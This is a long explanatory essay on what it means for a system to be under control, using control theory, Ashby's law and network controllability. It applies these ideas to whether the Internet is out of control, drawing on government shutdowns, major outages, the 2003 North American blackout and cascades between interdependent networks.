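A network can be under control even if nobody is in charge of it. Winning and Bechtel point out that the control mechanisms in a living body often control one another in a network. Dennett made a similar point about the brain in an abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*. He wrote that the brain has no "Boss Neuron" and that shifting coalitions of neural circuits compete to determine what a person will think about next. But a living body has an advantage over many other networks. Bechtel and Bich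 observe in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms* that organisms maintain themselves, and that their mechanisms must work when and how the organism needs them to. Companies that share a cable may have no such common need.

### How much control someone has

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, agrees with Dennett about desires. On his account, an agent exercises control by making its behaviour match an intention, or some other state that motivates it. He also explains how one agent can have more control than another. In his example, Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings the bat and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his intention caused the swing, but he was only lucky. If the ball had arrived an inch higher or one mile per hour faster, he would probably have missed.

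Shepherd defines the amount of control someone has as their rate of success across a large and sensibly chosen set of circumstances. Suppose Bill throws a dart at a bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, gets within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how accurate a throw must be to count as a success.

Bill has some control over where a dart lands until he lets go of it, because he can look at the board and adjust his arm. After that he has none, since nobody can steer a dart in flight. His loss of control makes no difference if the air is still, but if someone opens a window while the dart is in flight, even a perfect throw may miss.

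Shepherd's measure also helps to explain how people can lose control without noticing. A driver might keep her car on the road every day for a year, always in dry weather, while her tyres gradually wear smooth. By the end of the year she has much less control on wet roads, but she may not notice until she skids in the rain. Whether she has lost control before then depends on whether the set of circumstances includes wet roads, and Shepherd leaves that choice to whoever does the measuring.

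### Two tanks and one tap

Engineers can ask what a controller is able to do without asking what it wants. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought Dennett should have been more concrete about this. In *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), he recalled a definition of "can" that he and Patrick Hayes had given in 1969, using simple machines that send each other signals. For example, machine 1 can put machine 3 into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from machine 1 would have that effect, even if machine 1 never sends those signals.

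Control theory asks a similar question about systems that change continuously. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some course of inputs will bring it to any other state in a finite time. Suppose that one tap feeds two identical tanks equally, and that each tank drains at a rate proportional to its water level. If x₁ and x₂ are the levels and u is the flow into each tank, then in suitable units:

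dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the tap:

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂)

Any difference between the levels therefore shrinks at a rate the tap doesn't affect. If the levels start equal, they stay equal. Even with perfect information and unlimited time, an operator couldn't bring one tank to 50 centimetres and the other to 80.

A standard test, due to Rudolf Kalman, gives the same answer without solving the equations. It applies to a system written as dx/dt = Ax + Bu. Here A = −I, because each level falls in proportion to itself and doesn't affect the other, and B = (1, 1), because the tap raises both levels equally. B is the direction in which the tap pushes the system, and AB is the direction in which that push then develops. The system is controllable if B and AB don't lie along the same line, so that the matrix [B AB] has rank 2. But AB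 = (−1, −1), which is −B, so the rank is 1 and the operator can only push the levels up or down together.

Suppose someone drills a larger hole in the second tank, so that it drains twice as fast. AB becomes (−1, −2), which is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the rank is 2. If the tap can also draw water out, it can bring the tanks to any pair of levels. Even a tap that only adds water can now make the levels differ. If the operator quickly fills both tanks to 100 centimetres and turns off the tap, the second tank will be down to 25 centimetres by the time the first has fallen to 50.

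Dennett's rule that each degree of freedom needs its own control is therefore slightly too strict, because one control can serve two degrees of freedom if they respond to it differently. But holding a system in a state is harder than reaching it. The levels stay constant only if each tank loses water as fast as it gains it, which here means the first level must be exactly twice the second. The operator needs a second tap to hold both tanks at any levels she likes. Many drones have a similar limitation. A quadcopter can move in three directions and turn about three axes but has only four propellers, so it can't stay tilted and hover in one place.

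A system can also pass the rank test and still be impossible to control in practice, because the test doesn't measure how much input is needed. If the second tank drains only 1% faster than the first, the rank is still 2 and the system is controllable. But someone who starts with equal levels and can only add water would have to fill the tanks to about 10 metres to make their levels differ by 10 centimetres.

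### Steering a network

Controlling a large network may require acting on most of its parts or only a few. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains a method that Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási published in 2011 for finding the number needed. They drew a network as nodes connected by arrows that show which nodes affect which. They looked for the largest set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Any node that none of these arrows points to is a "driver node" and needs its own input.

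If A affects B and B affects C, both arrows can belong to the set, so only A needs an input. But if a central node affects three others, the set can contain only one of the three arrows, because they all start at the same node. According to *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014), the number of driver nodes is the number of nodes minus the number of arrows in the set. Here that is 4 − 1 = 3, so the central node and two of the outer ones need inputs. The problem is much the same as with the identical tanks, because any change at the centre pushes all the outer nodes at once.

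*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports Liu and colleagues' finding that the number of driver nodes depended mainly on how connections were distributed among the nodes. Dense networks whose nodes had similar numbers of connections needed only a few. Driver nodes also tended not to be the hubs, the nodes with the most connections. Someone who takes over the hubs may therefore greatly influence a network and still be unable to steer it.

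Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in 2012 that such results depend on how one describes the nodes. Liu and colleagues mostly assumed that a node changes only when another node or an outside input acts on it. Many real things also change by themselves, as when a tank drains or a hot drink cools. Representing this requires an arrow from each node back to itself.

These extra arrows greatly change the number of inputs needed. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that if every node has an arrow to itself, those arrows form a largest possible set, with one pointing to each node. A single input is then enough, although it may have to be connected to every node. Cowan and colleagues concluded that the number of inputs a network needs depends on its nodes' own dynamics rather than on how many connections they have. The identical tanks are an exception, since each drains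 by itself but one tap still isn't enough. They drain at exactly the same rate, and the method doesn't account for such coincidences.

Both sides used linear equations like those for the tanks, in which doubling every cause doubles the effect. Liu and colleagues defended this by arguing that the controllability of nonlinear systems is in many ways structurally similar to that of linear ones. *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019) rejects that defence. Changing one assumption can reduce the number of inputs needed to control a four-node network from three to one, so it would be unwise to use a map of a real network's connections to judge whether anyone can control it.

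### Ashby's law

Even a controllable system may be hard to regulate if its surroundings keep disturbing it. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on this in the 1950s, which he called the law of requisite variety. A regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances that it must counter. More exactly, suppose that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the regulator responds to them in the same way. Then:

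number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A gardener, for example, wants to keep her greenhouse at 25 degrees. The temperature outside may be 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 degrees, and her heater has three settings, which add 0, 10 or 20 degrees. With six disturbances and three responses, she can't keep the greenhouse to fewer than two temperatures. She can keep it to two, 20 and 25 degrees, by using the high setting when it is 0 or 5 degrees outside, the medium setting at 10 or 15, and no heat at 20 or 25. To keep the greenhouse at 25 all the time, she would need six settings.

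Besides having enough settings, the gardener needs the right ones and has to know which to use. The law also doesn't cover how bad the outcomes are. If the three settings added 0, 5 and 10 degrees, she could still limit the greenhouse to two temperatures, but they would be 10 and 25.

A regulator with too few responses can sometimes keep control if someone reduces the disturbances, as the gardener could by insulating the greenhouse. Disturbances can also grow. If a heatwave raises the outside temperature to 35 degrees, she loses control of the greenhouse even though her heater works as well as ever. People can therefore lose control of a system without any fault in it or mistake by its operators, because it meets a disturbance for which they have no response.

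### Five ways for a system to be out of control

People call a system out of control in several different situations, which call for different remedies. The following list is not a standard classification, and more than one of the conditions can hold at once:

1. No one can steer it. In a high wind, firefighters can't choose which way a wildfire goes, though they may still be able to put it out.
2. No one can stop it. If a lorry's brakes fail on a long hill, its driver can't bring it to a halt, though he can still steer it around other cars.
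3. Someone could stop it, but only at a price that people will not pay. Firefighters could halt a wildfire by clearing a wide strip through a village, but the villagers refuse to let them demolish their houses.
4. Another agent steers it. A hijacker takes over an airliner and flies it to a city of his choice.
5. It steers itself against people. A horse that wants to go home turns back towards its stable whenever the rider relaxes the reins.

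A system needs a goal of its own only if it steers itself against people. In a hijacking, the goal is the hijacker's, and the aircraft still goes wherever the person at the controls sends it. The passengers can try to bargain with the hijacker or overpower him, but in a runaway lorry there is nobody to bargain with.

Steering a system and stopping it are separate abilities, but having one can help with the other. A lorry driver whose brakes have failed can still stop by steering into a gravel escape lane, if there is one beside the road.

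It is debatable whether people have lost control of a system that they could stop only by accepting heavy losses. One could say that the villagers are still in control and have chosen to risk the fire. But they may have had a much better choice when they built the village and could easily have left a strip of land clear. Each house they then built on the strip added to what they would lose by clearing it. By the time of the fire, they can still stop it in the engineer's sense, but not on terms they can accept. This condition is the closest to the dependence that worried Dennett.

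A system can work against people without being clever. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tsvibt (2022) imagined someone setting a thermostat to 90 degrees Fahrenheit (32 Celsius) and then switching on an air conditioner in the window. The room still gets hot, and a stronger air conditioner only makes the furnace work harder. A similar conflict occurred in two deadly crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019. A faulty sensor reading indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, so the flight-control software kept pushing it down, even after the pilots had corrected it. The software had no intent to harm anyone and was pursuing a narrow goal using false information.

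A system can be out of control without anyone having *lost* control of it. If lightning starts a wildfire in a remote forest, nobody ever controlled that fire. Campers who let their campfire spread have lost control of theirs, because they could have put it out an hour earlier. Loss of control in this broad sense means only that somebody could once bring the system into the state they wanted and no longer can, though AI laws and risk reports define the term more narrowly. The campers have lost control even though the fire has no goals and nobody else has gained control of it.

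## Whether the Internet is out of control

The Internet could be out of control in some of these five ways but not others. It is easiest to check whether anyone can steer it, because in 2022 a government asked the organisation that seemed most likely to have that power to use it.

### Who decides what

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's names and addresses, asking it to act against Russia's access to the Internet. He wanted ICANN to revoke Russian country domains such as .ru, and to arrange the revocation of the certificates that browsers use to check that a site is genuine. He also wanted it to shut down some of the root servers in Russia, which help computers to look up web addresses. Marby (2022), ICANN's chief executive, refused these requests in his reply and wrote that no single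 actor could control the Internet or shut it down.

ICANN had little of the power that Fedorov hoped to use. For country domains, it mainly checks requests from authorised people within the country, and its policies don't let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. TechSpot's *ICANN rejects request by Ukraine to kick Russia off the internet* reports that other organisations issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers. Ukraine also approached RIPE NCC, which hands out IP addresses in Europe and the Middle East. RIPE NCC's board responded by restating its neutrality, according to Neylon (2022) in *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*.

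Marby also warned that disconnecting a country at another's request would permanently damage trust in the system. This is a different kind of reason, since someone who is able to act but has promised not to still has some control. But ICANN's influence rests largely on that promise. Network operators use its list of domains because they trust it, and if ICANN began deleting countries, some operators would probably switch to a copy of the old list.

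A registry that hands out internet addresses can evidently have similar trouble deciding what happens to them afterwards. There are five registries, each serving one region, and AFRINIC serves Africa. *The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026), a newsletter from the measurement company IPinfo, reports a test of where addresses are in use. Because no signal travels faster than light, a computer that replies within a few milliseconds can't be on the other side of an ocean. Of the AFRINIC addresses that IPinfo could measure, 2.43% replied from outside Africa. The other registries all had smaller shares outside their own regions. Most of the AFRINIC addresses in use outside Africa belonged to four blocks registered to a single company, which has been in court with AFRINIC since 2021.

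Tens of thousands of separately run networks carry the Internet's data. The operators of each network announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours decide for themselves whether to send traffic that way. Nobody has to approve an announcement first, even one that an operator makes by mistake.

Engineers agree on common technical rules in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes standards but can't force anyone to adopt them. Similarly, software makers can publish fixes but can't force anyone to install them. In October 2026 the team behind PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to João's figures, two weeks later 49% of the live sites that IPinfo checked on supported versions showed a fixed version. On older versions, which had no official fix, the figure was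 1.3%. These are minimum figures, because some hosting companies repair PHP without changing the version number it reports.

The results depended heavily on who ran the servers. At shared hosting companies such as GoDaddy, 96% of customers' sites on supported versions showed the fix, compared with 23% on cloud servers whose owners do their own updates. So the Internet is easier to control where fewer people run it. But concentration also spreads mistakes more widely. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a faulty fix that reached its systems worldwide within weeks, and in November it helped bring down the company's business email for almost a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

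Governments can overrule all of these people within their borders. The analyst Stowe Boyd, interviewed for *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), described the result as a patchwork of internets constrained by different governments. Outside its territory, though, a government usually has to ask, as Ukraine did.

Each part of the Internet is therefore partly under someone's control, but nobody can put the whole into whatever state they want. The lack of a single controller matters less when everyone wants the same thing. A living body has no single controller either, and João observes that competing companies warn each other of trouble and help each other recover, often within hours. It becomes a problem when people disagree about what the Internet should do, or when a change works only if everybody makes it.

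### Who can switch it off

Shutting down the Internet is easier than directing what it does, at least within one country. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered the country's four operators to cut off Internet access and mobile phone service. Egypt was offline for five days, which cost its economy $90 million, according to *Крупнейшие сбои и блокировки интернета в мире* (2026), a history of outages in the Russian newspaper Ведомости. Chinese authorities had kept the Xinjiang region offline for ten months in 2009 and 2010. They restored access in stages, starting with state news sites.

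Such orders have become common. Access Now (2026), a digital rights group, and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Wire (2026) reports that only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, and that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. The count includes blocks on particular platforms, so it measures government interference with the Internet in general, not only complete shutdowns.

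Some governments have turned off the internet in their countries. RTTNews' *2024 Worst Year For Internet Shutdowns Since 2016* (2026) notes that the Taliban ordered a nationwide shutdown in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2025. Ugandan authorities dismissed talk of an election shutdown as false on 5 January 2026 and ordered one eight days later. Traffic at the country's main exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026).

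Iran's 2026 Internet shutdown was the longest national shutdown on record. The government had already cut off most access for much of January, during protests, and did so again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1% of its previous level. Traffic began to recover on 26 May, 87 days later, after the president asked for the Internet to reopen. On that first day, it peaked at 40% of the year's highest level, and more than 90% of the country's web requests came from Tehran. On 5 June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) still described slow connections and blocked apps.

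Iran's method gave the government finer control than a complete shutdown would have. The country's networks kept announcing most of their IPv4 addresses (the older type) to the rest of the world, so Iran still appeared reachable. Cloudflare inferred that the authorities were filtering traffic, perhaps by allowing only what was on an approved list. Filtering lets a government keep some people online, and New Lines Magazine (2026) describes the blackout as one for "ordinary users".

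But Iran's government could cut off only its own population. While about 90 million Iranians were offline, nearly everyone else's connection still worked. To switch off the whole Internet, almost every government would have to give the same order, or almost every operator would have to agree to stop. In some countries, a government's order may no longer be enough to cut off even its own population. João reports that satellite connections from Starlink, owned by the American company SpaceX, carried 60% of the Internet requests that IPinfo measured from Niger and 55% of those from South Sudan. To cut those users off, a government would need SpaceX's help or a way to block Starlink's signals.

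Fred Baker, then chairman of the Internet Society's board, argued against this worry in a survey response in Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006), writing that a computer will never be completely out of control until it can stop people from pulling out its plug. This is true of a single computer, which its owner can unplug, but the Internet runs on millions of computers, and nobody can reach the plugs of more than a few.

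Pekka Nikander, an engineer at Ericsson, gave a more careful answer to the same survey. He thought that no technical change was irreversible as long as human beings controlled the police and other armed forces, but added that the reversal might be a "socioeconomic collapse". If so, people could stop the Internet but would refuse to because of the harm it would cause. Dennett worried about this kind of dependence. Egypt and Iran complicate the point, because their governments did shut down the Internet despite the harm, although most of it fell on people who had no part in the decision.

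### Living without it

In his 2015 essay on the singularity, Dennett warned that if the Internet crashed, people would panic and could destroy their society within days. Iran's 87-day blackout is the longest test of this so far. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that young people who worked online lost their incomes, online businesses closed, and families struggled to reach each other. One woman in Tehran could barely speak to her sons abroad for months. But Iranian society did not collapse during the blackout, even though the country was at war.

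This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that any long blackout is fatal, because Iranians kept a domestic network when they lost the global Internet. Khaleej Times' *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reports that domestic websites worked throughout the war, and SBS (2026) describes a slow national network with a few basic services. In principle, a hospital in Tehran could still reach a server in Isfahan. Iran had built this network for censorship, but it was in effect also a backup. It is also hard to separate the blackout's harm from the war's, partly because the blackout made its effects difficult to observe. Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) points out that almost no independent information was leaving the country, so aid organisations could hardly tell what people needed.

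Accidents have also shown how much people depend on networked systems. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke the undersea cable that linked Tonga to the rest of the world. Tongans relied on a few satellite links for about five weeks, until a ship repaired the cable to the main island. That July, the network of the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers was down for most of a day. Debit-card payments failed across the country, even for people who weren't Rogers customers, and many shops accepted only cash. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The Internet was working normally, but airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. A plan for working without the Internet would have helped in Tonga and Canada, but hospitals whose computers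 had crashed needed a way to work without them.

The outages of late 2025 affected far more people, though for a shorter time. A fault in the automated system that manages some of the network address records at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted services from streaming to online shops over more than 15 hours. A failure at Cloudflare lasted nearly five hours. BetaNews' *2025's biggest internet outages and what caused them* (2025) lists more than 17 million user complaints to the website Downdetector about AWS and 3.3 million about Cloudflare. These figures don't show how many people were affected, and they are a poor measure of how much anyone suffered. For example, a breakdown of Sony's PlayStation Network drew 3.9 million complaints, more than Cloudflare's, mostly because people couldn't play games.

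The Microsoft failure of November 2026 affected more important services than games. It lasted from 12 to 13 November, and Downdetector recorded problems in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that several British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned that prescriptions might be late, and a European bond repurchase had to be halted. A credit rating agency estimated the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

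People mostly coped with the outage by finding other ways to communicate. The police told the public to telephone. Air India rerouted its email, and its flights were unaffected. Microsoft's chat and video meetings worked for most of the outage, so many colleagues who couldn't email each other could still talk. Microsoft also set its servers to keep trying to deliver each message for 48 hours instead of 24, and later found that no business emails had permanently disappeared, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

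Later on 13 November, a fault in a separate communications network led the US Federal Aviation Administration to stop departures across the country for about four hours. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air at the time landed safely. Controllers still had some radio and radar. Airlines cancelled some 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the fault. Aviation can respond to a failed network fairly safely by landing aircraft and stopping departures. A hospital can postpone some operations, but its patients still need care while the network is down.

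Such failures may be getting more frequent. Financial Express cites a tracker run by Control Plane, which counted 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare from January 2020 to 10 November 2026. Eighteen were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year over the previous six years. One company's count is weak evidence, particularly if the company has become better at noticing outages. João also points out that clusters like the one in November have happened before.

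None of these cases tests Dennett's main fear. The outages that reached many countries ended within about a day and affected only some services, while those that lasted for weeks stayed within one country or region. Dennett told his TED audience that the task would be to get through the first 48 hours, and no failure since then has cut most of the world off from most of the Internet for even that long.

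Every case also left most of the world connected and able to help. Tonga could wait for a repair ship because the ship's owners still had working communications, and Microsoft's engineers could work on the email failure using systems that had not failed. After a worldwide crash, the people repairing the Internet would have to find each other, order parts and look up instructions without it. Recovery from many local outages therefore does not show that people could survive a global one.

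Restarting could also be harder than the existing cases suggest. When Microsoft's servers came back, the backlog of traffic overwhelmed them and they failed again. The Internet depends on electricity. In the North American blackout of August 2003, the large Internet providers kept running, but more than 3,000 local networks lost their connections, according to Ведомости. A long failure of both systems would be much worse than a failure of either alone, because people would need each to repair the other.

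There is a little evidence on panic, which Dennett feared most. From late October 2026, posts on TikTok, X and Facebook warned Americans of a blackout lasting between three and 90 days. The rumour peaked on 17 November, the day of a planned test of the national alert system, after a week in which several large organisations had suffered real faults. Some Costco shoppers bought emergency supplies, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*, which cites Bloomberg. This is far from society destroying itself, but it happened while the Internet was working, and the false story reached people through the Internet. In a real blackout, both rumours and corrections would spread more slowly.

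### A forecast from 2006

Experts considered whether technology would escape control well before Dennett wrote about the Internet. For *The Future of the Internet II*, Anderson and Rainie (2006) asked 742 people, many of them Internet pioneers, about a scenario for 2020. Automated systems would remove people so completely from some key activities, such as surveillance and security, that "technology beyond our control" would create dangers and dependencies. Nobody would recognise these until they were impossible to reverse. Of the respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% didn't answer. The sample was not random, so these figures describe only the people who replied.

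Many engineers and computer scientists disagreed, often objecting to the words "impossible to reverse". David Clark of MIT, one of the Internet's early designers, expected people to keep the ability to regulate such systems. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University observed that replacing telephone operators with machines had not led to dangers and dependencies. But Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union warned that people barely understood how one network's failure could multiply through others. Gwynne Kostin of the US Department of Homeland Security recalled that during Hurricane Katrina, when there was no electricity or Internet access, someone proposed a data standard for emergencies. She thought backups that didn't rely on technology would become more important even as people kept forgetting about them.

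Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, said that people always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was an airline agent who tells a customer that the computer won't allow something, although someone chose to program it that way. The airline can still change its rule, but the agent and the customer can't. So whether people have kept control depends partly on which people are meant.

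It is hard to say who was right, partly because the scenario made several claims at once. Someone could agree that automation would create dependencies but deny that these would be irreversible, and Anderson and Rainie found that many respondents qualified their answers in this way. Also, if nobody can recognise a danger until it is too late, an absence of visible trouble in 2020 was compatible with both answers. Vogels and colleagues reviewed eight of the old forecasts that year, but not this one.

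The Microsoft failure fits half of the scenario, because the defect escaped Microsoft's tests and lay unnoticed in the company's servers for more than three months. But engineers reversed it within about a day of the trouble starting. The Internet as a whole would be much harder to reverse. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, told Vogels and colleagues that it had acquired what the historian Thomas Hughes called "technological momentum", meaning that society has arranged so much around a technology that it can hardly go back. But people noticed this happening for decades and mostly welcomed it.

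beSpacific reports that in a later survey by the same two centres, 56% of 540 experts expected that the smart machines of 2035 would not be designed to let people easily control most of the decisions that technology helps them make. This suggests more pessimism, but the question was about how companies will design their products, so the answers can't show whether opinion about irreversible dangers has changed since 2006.

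### Which kinds of control are missing

Nobody can steer the Internet as a whole, and no single government or company can stop it. Governments can cut off their own populations' access, as Iran's did. They have never tested whether they could stop it everywhere by acting together, and they have little reason to try.

No other agent has taken over the Internet either, though attackers do seize parts of it. João describes a flaw in a single website-testing tool that let an attacker put malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations in one day. But the lack of central control that frustrated Ukraine also protects everyone from a takeover of the whole network, because there is no single place from which to control it.

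The Internet also does not steer itself against people. If it had been trying to keep everyone connected, it should have looked for ways around Iran's filters. Instead, Iranians looked for them, while traffic stayed at around 1% of its normal level for almost three months.

The Internet is best described as something people could stop using, but only by accepting losses that most of them would refuse. The Iranian case shows that a country can survive three months without the global network, though with serious harm. Nobody knows how much harm it would do to lose everything at once for two weeks. The drills that Dennett proposed in 2013 would be a way to start finding out with little harm, since a city could practise for a weekend while the rest of the world stayed online to help.

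## How networks without goals cause harm

When a network fails, it harms the people who rely on it, and a large network can fail badly even when nobody attacks it. Small faults can combine, a failure can pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other, and parts that each behave sensibly can together make things worse.

### Small faults that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways the operators didn't foresee and can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that they have so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. According to an encyclopedia entry on the book, complexity alone isn't enough, because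 if two parts fail in an unexpected combination, operators with plenty of time can solve the problem before it becomes critical.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design. They are neither common nor expected, as an article on electric power in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) points out. According to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by an American health agency, he thought that a major accident becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to improve safety. Even a system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a century.

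The North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, is a good test of the theory. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its origin to FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the software that alerted FirstEnergy's operators to faults on the grid stalled, and the company had no system to warn them that it had. At 14:41 the server running the software failed. The stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

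Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing power lines. A line sags as it heats up, and the company had let trees grow too tall beneath several of its lines. At 15:05 a major line touched a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, which grew hotter and sagged further. A second line hit a tree at 15:32, at 88% of its rated load, and a third at 15:41, at 93%.

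A neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the information. MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, had software that could have predicted the overloads. An analyst there had turned off the software's automatic schedule while he fixed a fault, and he forgot to turn it back on before he went to lunch.

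At 16:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected, this time because of the overload, and the failure spread far beyond Ohio. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Protective relays caused much of this spread. A relay disconnects a line when it measures a high current and a low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit. Badly overloaded lines produced the same readings, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, and the power shifted to other lines and overloaded them.

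The last few minutes fit Perrow's theory very well. The Task Force concluded that people can't stop such a cascade once it has started. The preceding hour fits less well, because the operators had time. At 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults. Later, FirstEnergy could have relieved the overloaded lines by deliberately cutting off many customers around Cleveland, but because of the software failure its operators didn't know that they needed to, and the grid lost the slack it still had. This interaction between software and trees, which have little to do with each other, is the kind that Perrow had in mind.

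But an untrimmed tree is a simple problem. The Task Force told the two governments that the blackout "could have been prevented". It listed seven violations of the industry's reliability rules and called first for making those rules compulsory, with substantial penalties for breaking them.

That conclusion favours Perrow's main critics, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick. They study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices they recommend, including constant vigilance, learning from near misses, and using simulation to imagine how things could fail. FirstEnergy did poorly by these standards. Its alarm software had failed before 2003, and a company that learned from near misses would probably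 have added a warning for when it failed again.

As Soule (2020) explains, Perrow believed that organisations running such systems face a dilemma that goes deeper than bad habits. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so it requires central authority and strict obedience to procedures. But complexity creates more decisions than a central authority can handle, so people on the spot must be free to improvise. In 2003 MISO did receive signals that FirstEnergy's lines had disconnected, but they appeared as changes in individual circuit breakers. Its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. Perrow would expect this at an overloaded centre, but it is weaker evidence that the dilemma has no solution, because better software could have matched the breakers to the lines. High-reliability researchers also reported that aircraft carriers follow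 a strict hierarchy in routine work and let the sailors nearest the problem take over in an emergency.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and mostly sided with Perrow. Both theories are hard to test because the accidents are so rare. If a power company has no disaster for 20 years, one side can credit its good practices and the other can say the disaster hasn't happened yet. Understanding Society raises the possibility that the high-reliability organisation is "more chimera than reality".

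Carroll (2015) and his co-authors believe that the two schools have talked past each other, partly by failing to distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers meant it to do. A system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. In 2003, many relays worked exactly as designed and still spread the blackout. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, therefore argue that the high-reliability school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and that engineers should design for the safety of the system as a whole. That seems right about the relays, though it would not have fixed the failure to trim the trees.

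### Failures that pass between networks

The Internet depends on electricity, and power companies need communications to control the grid. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2010, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how much damage two such networks can survive. They imagined networks A and B with equal numbers of nodes and random links within each network. Each node in A depends on its own partner in B, and the partner depends on it, as a computer might control the power station that supplies its electricity. A node works only if it belongs to the main cluster, the one connected group that contains a sizeable fraction of the network.

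It helps to start with a single network. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes left after the initial damage, and P the fraction of the original nodes that still work in the end. A node works if it survived the damage and at least one of its links leads to another working node. It has kP such links on average, and because the links are random, the chance that it has none is e^(−kP). So:

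P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

When P is very small, the right-hand side is about pkP. If pk is less than 1, the only solution is P = 0, and the network has broken into small clusters. With four links per node, this happens when p drops to 1/4, which means removing 75% of the nodes at random. The main cluster shrinks gradually as the number of removed nodes approaches that point.

With two interdependent networks, a node needs a link to a working node in its own network, and its partner needs one too. The two networks are wired independently, so the probabilities multiply:

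P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

When P is very small, the right-hand side is now about pk²P², which is much smaller than P. A tiny main cluster therefore can't hold itself together, and the networks either keep a large one or lose everything. To find the threshold, write x for kP and rearrange:

pk = x / (1 − e^(−x))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. The networks can therefore survive only if p is at least 2.4554/k. With four links per node, that is about 0.614, so removing 39% of the nodes destroys both networks. At the threshold, P is 1.2564/4, so 31% of the nodes still work, and any further damage reduces this to zero. A single network with the same initial damage would keep 54% of its nodes working.

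The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues also show how the collapse unfolds. If the initial damage removes 40% of the nodes in A, along with their partners in B, some of the remaining nodes in A lose their connection to the main cluster, and only 53% of the original nodes still work. The partners of these working nodes have lost some of their neighbours in B, which reduces the figure to 43%. The failure then passes back to A, and the next three steps leave 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses slow to about 1.5 percentage points per step from the seventh step to the ninth, then speed up again until the fifteenth step leaves nothing. An observer might well think during the slowdown that the worst was over.

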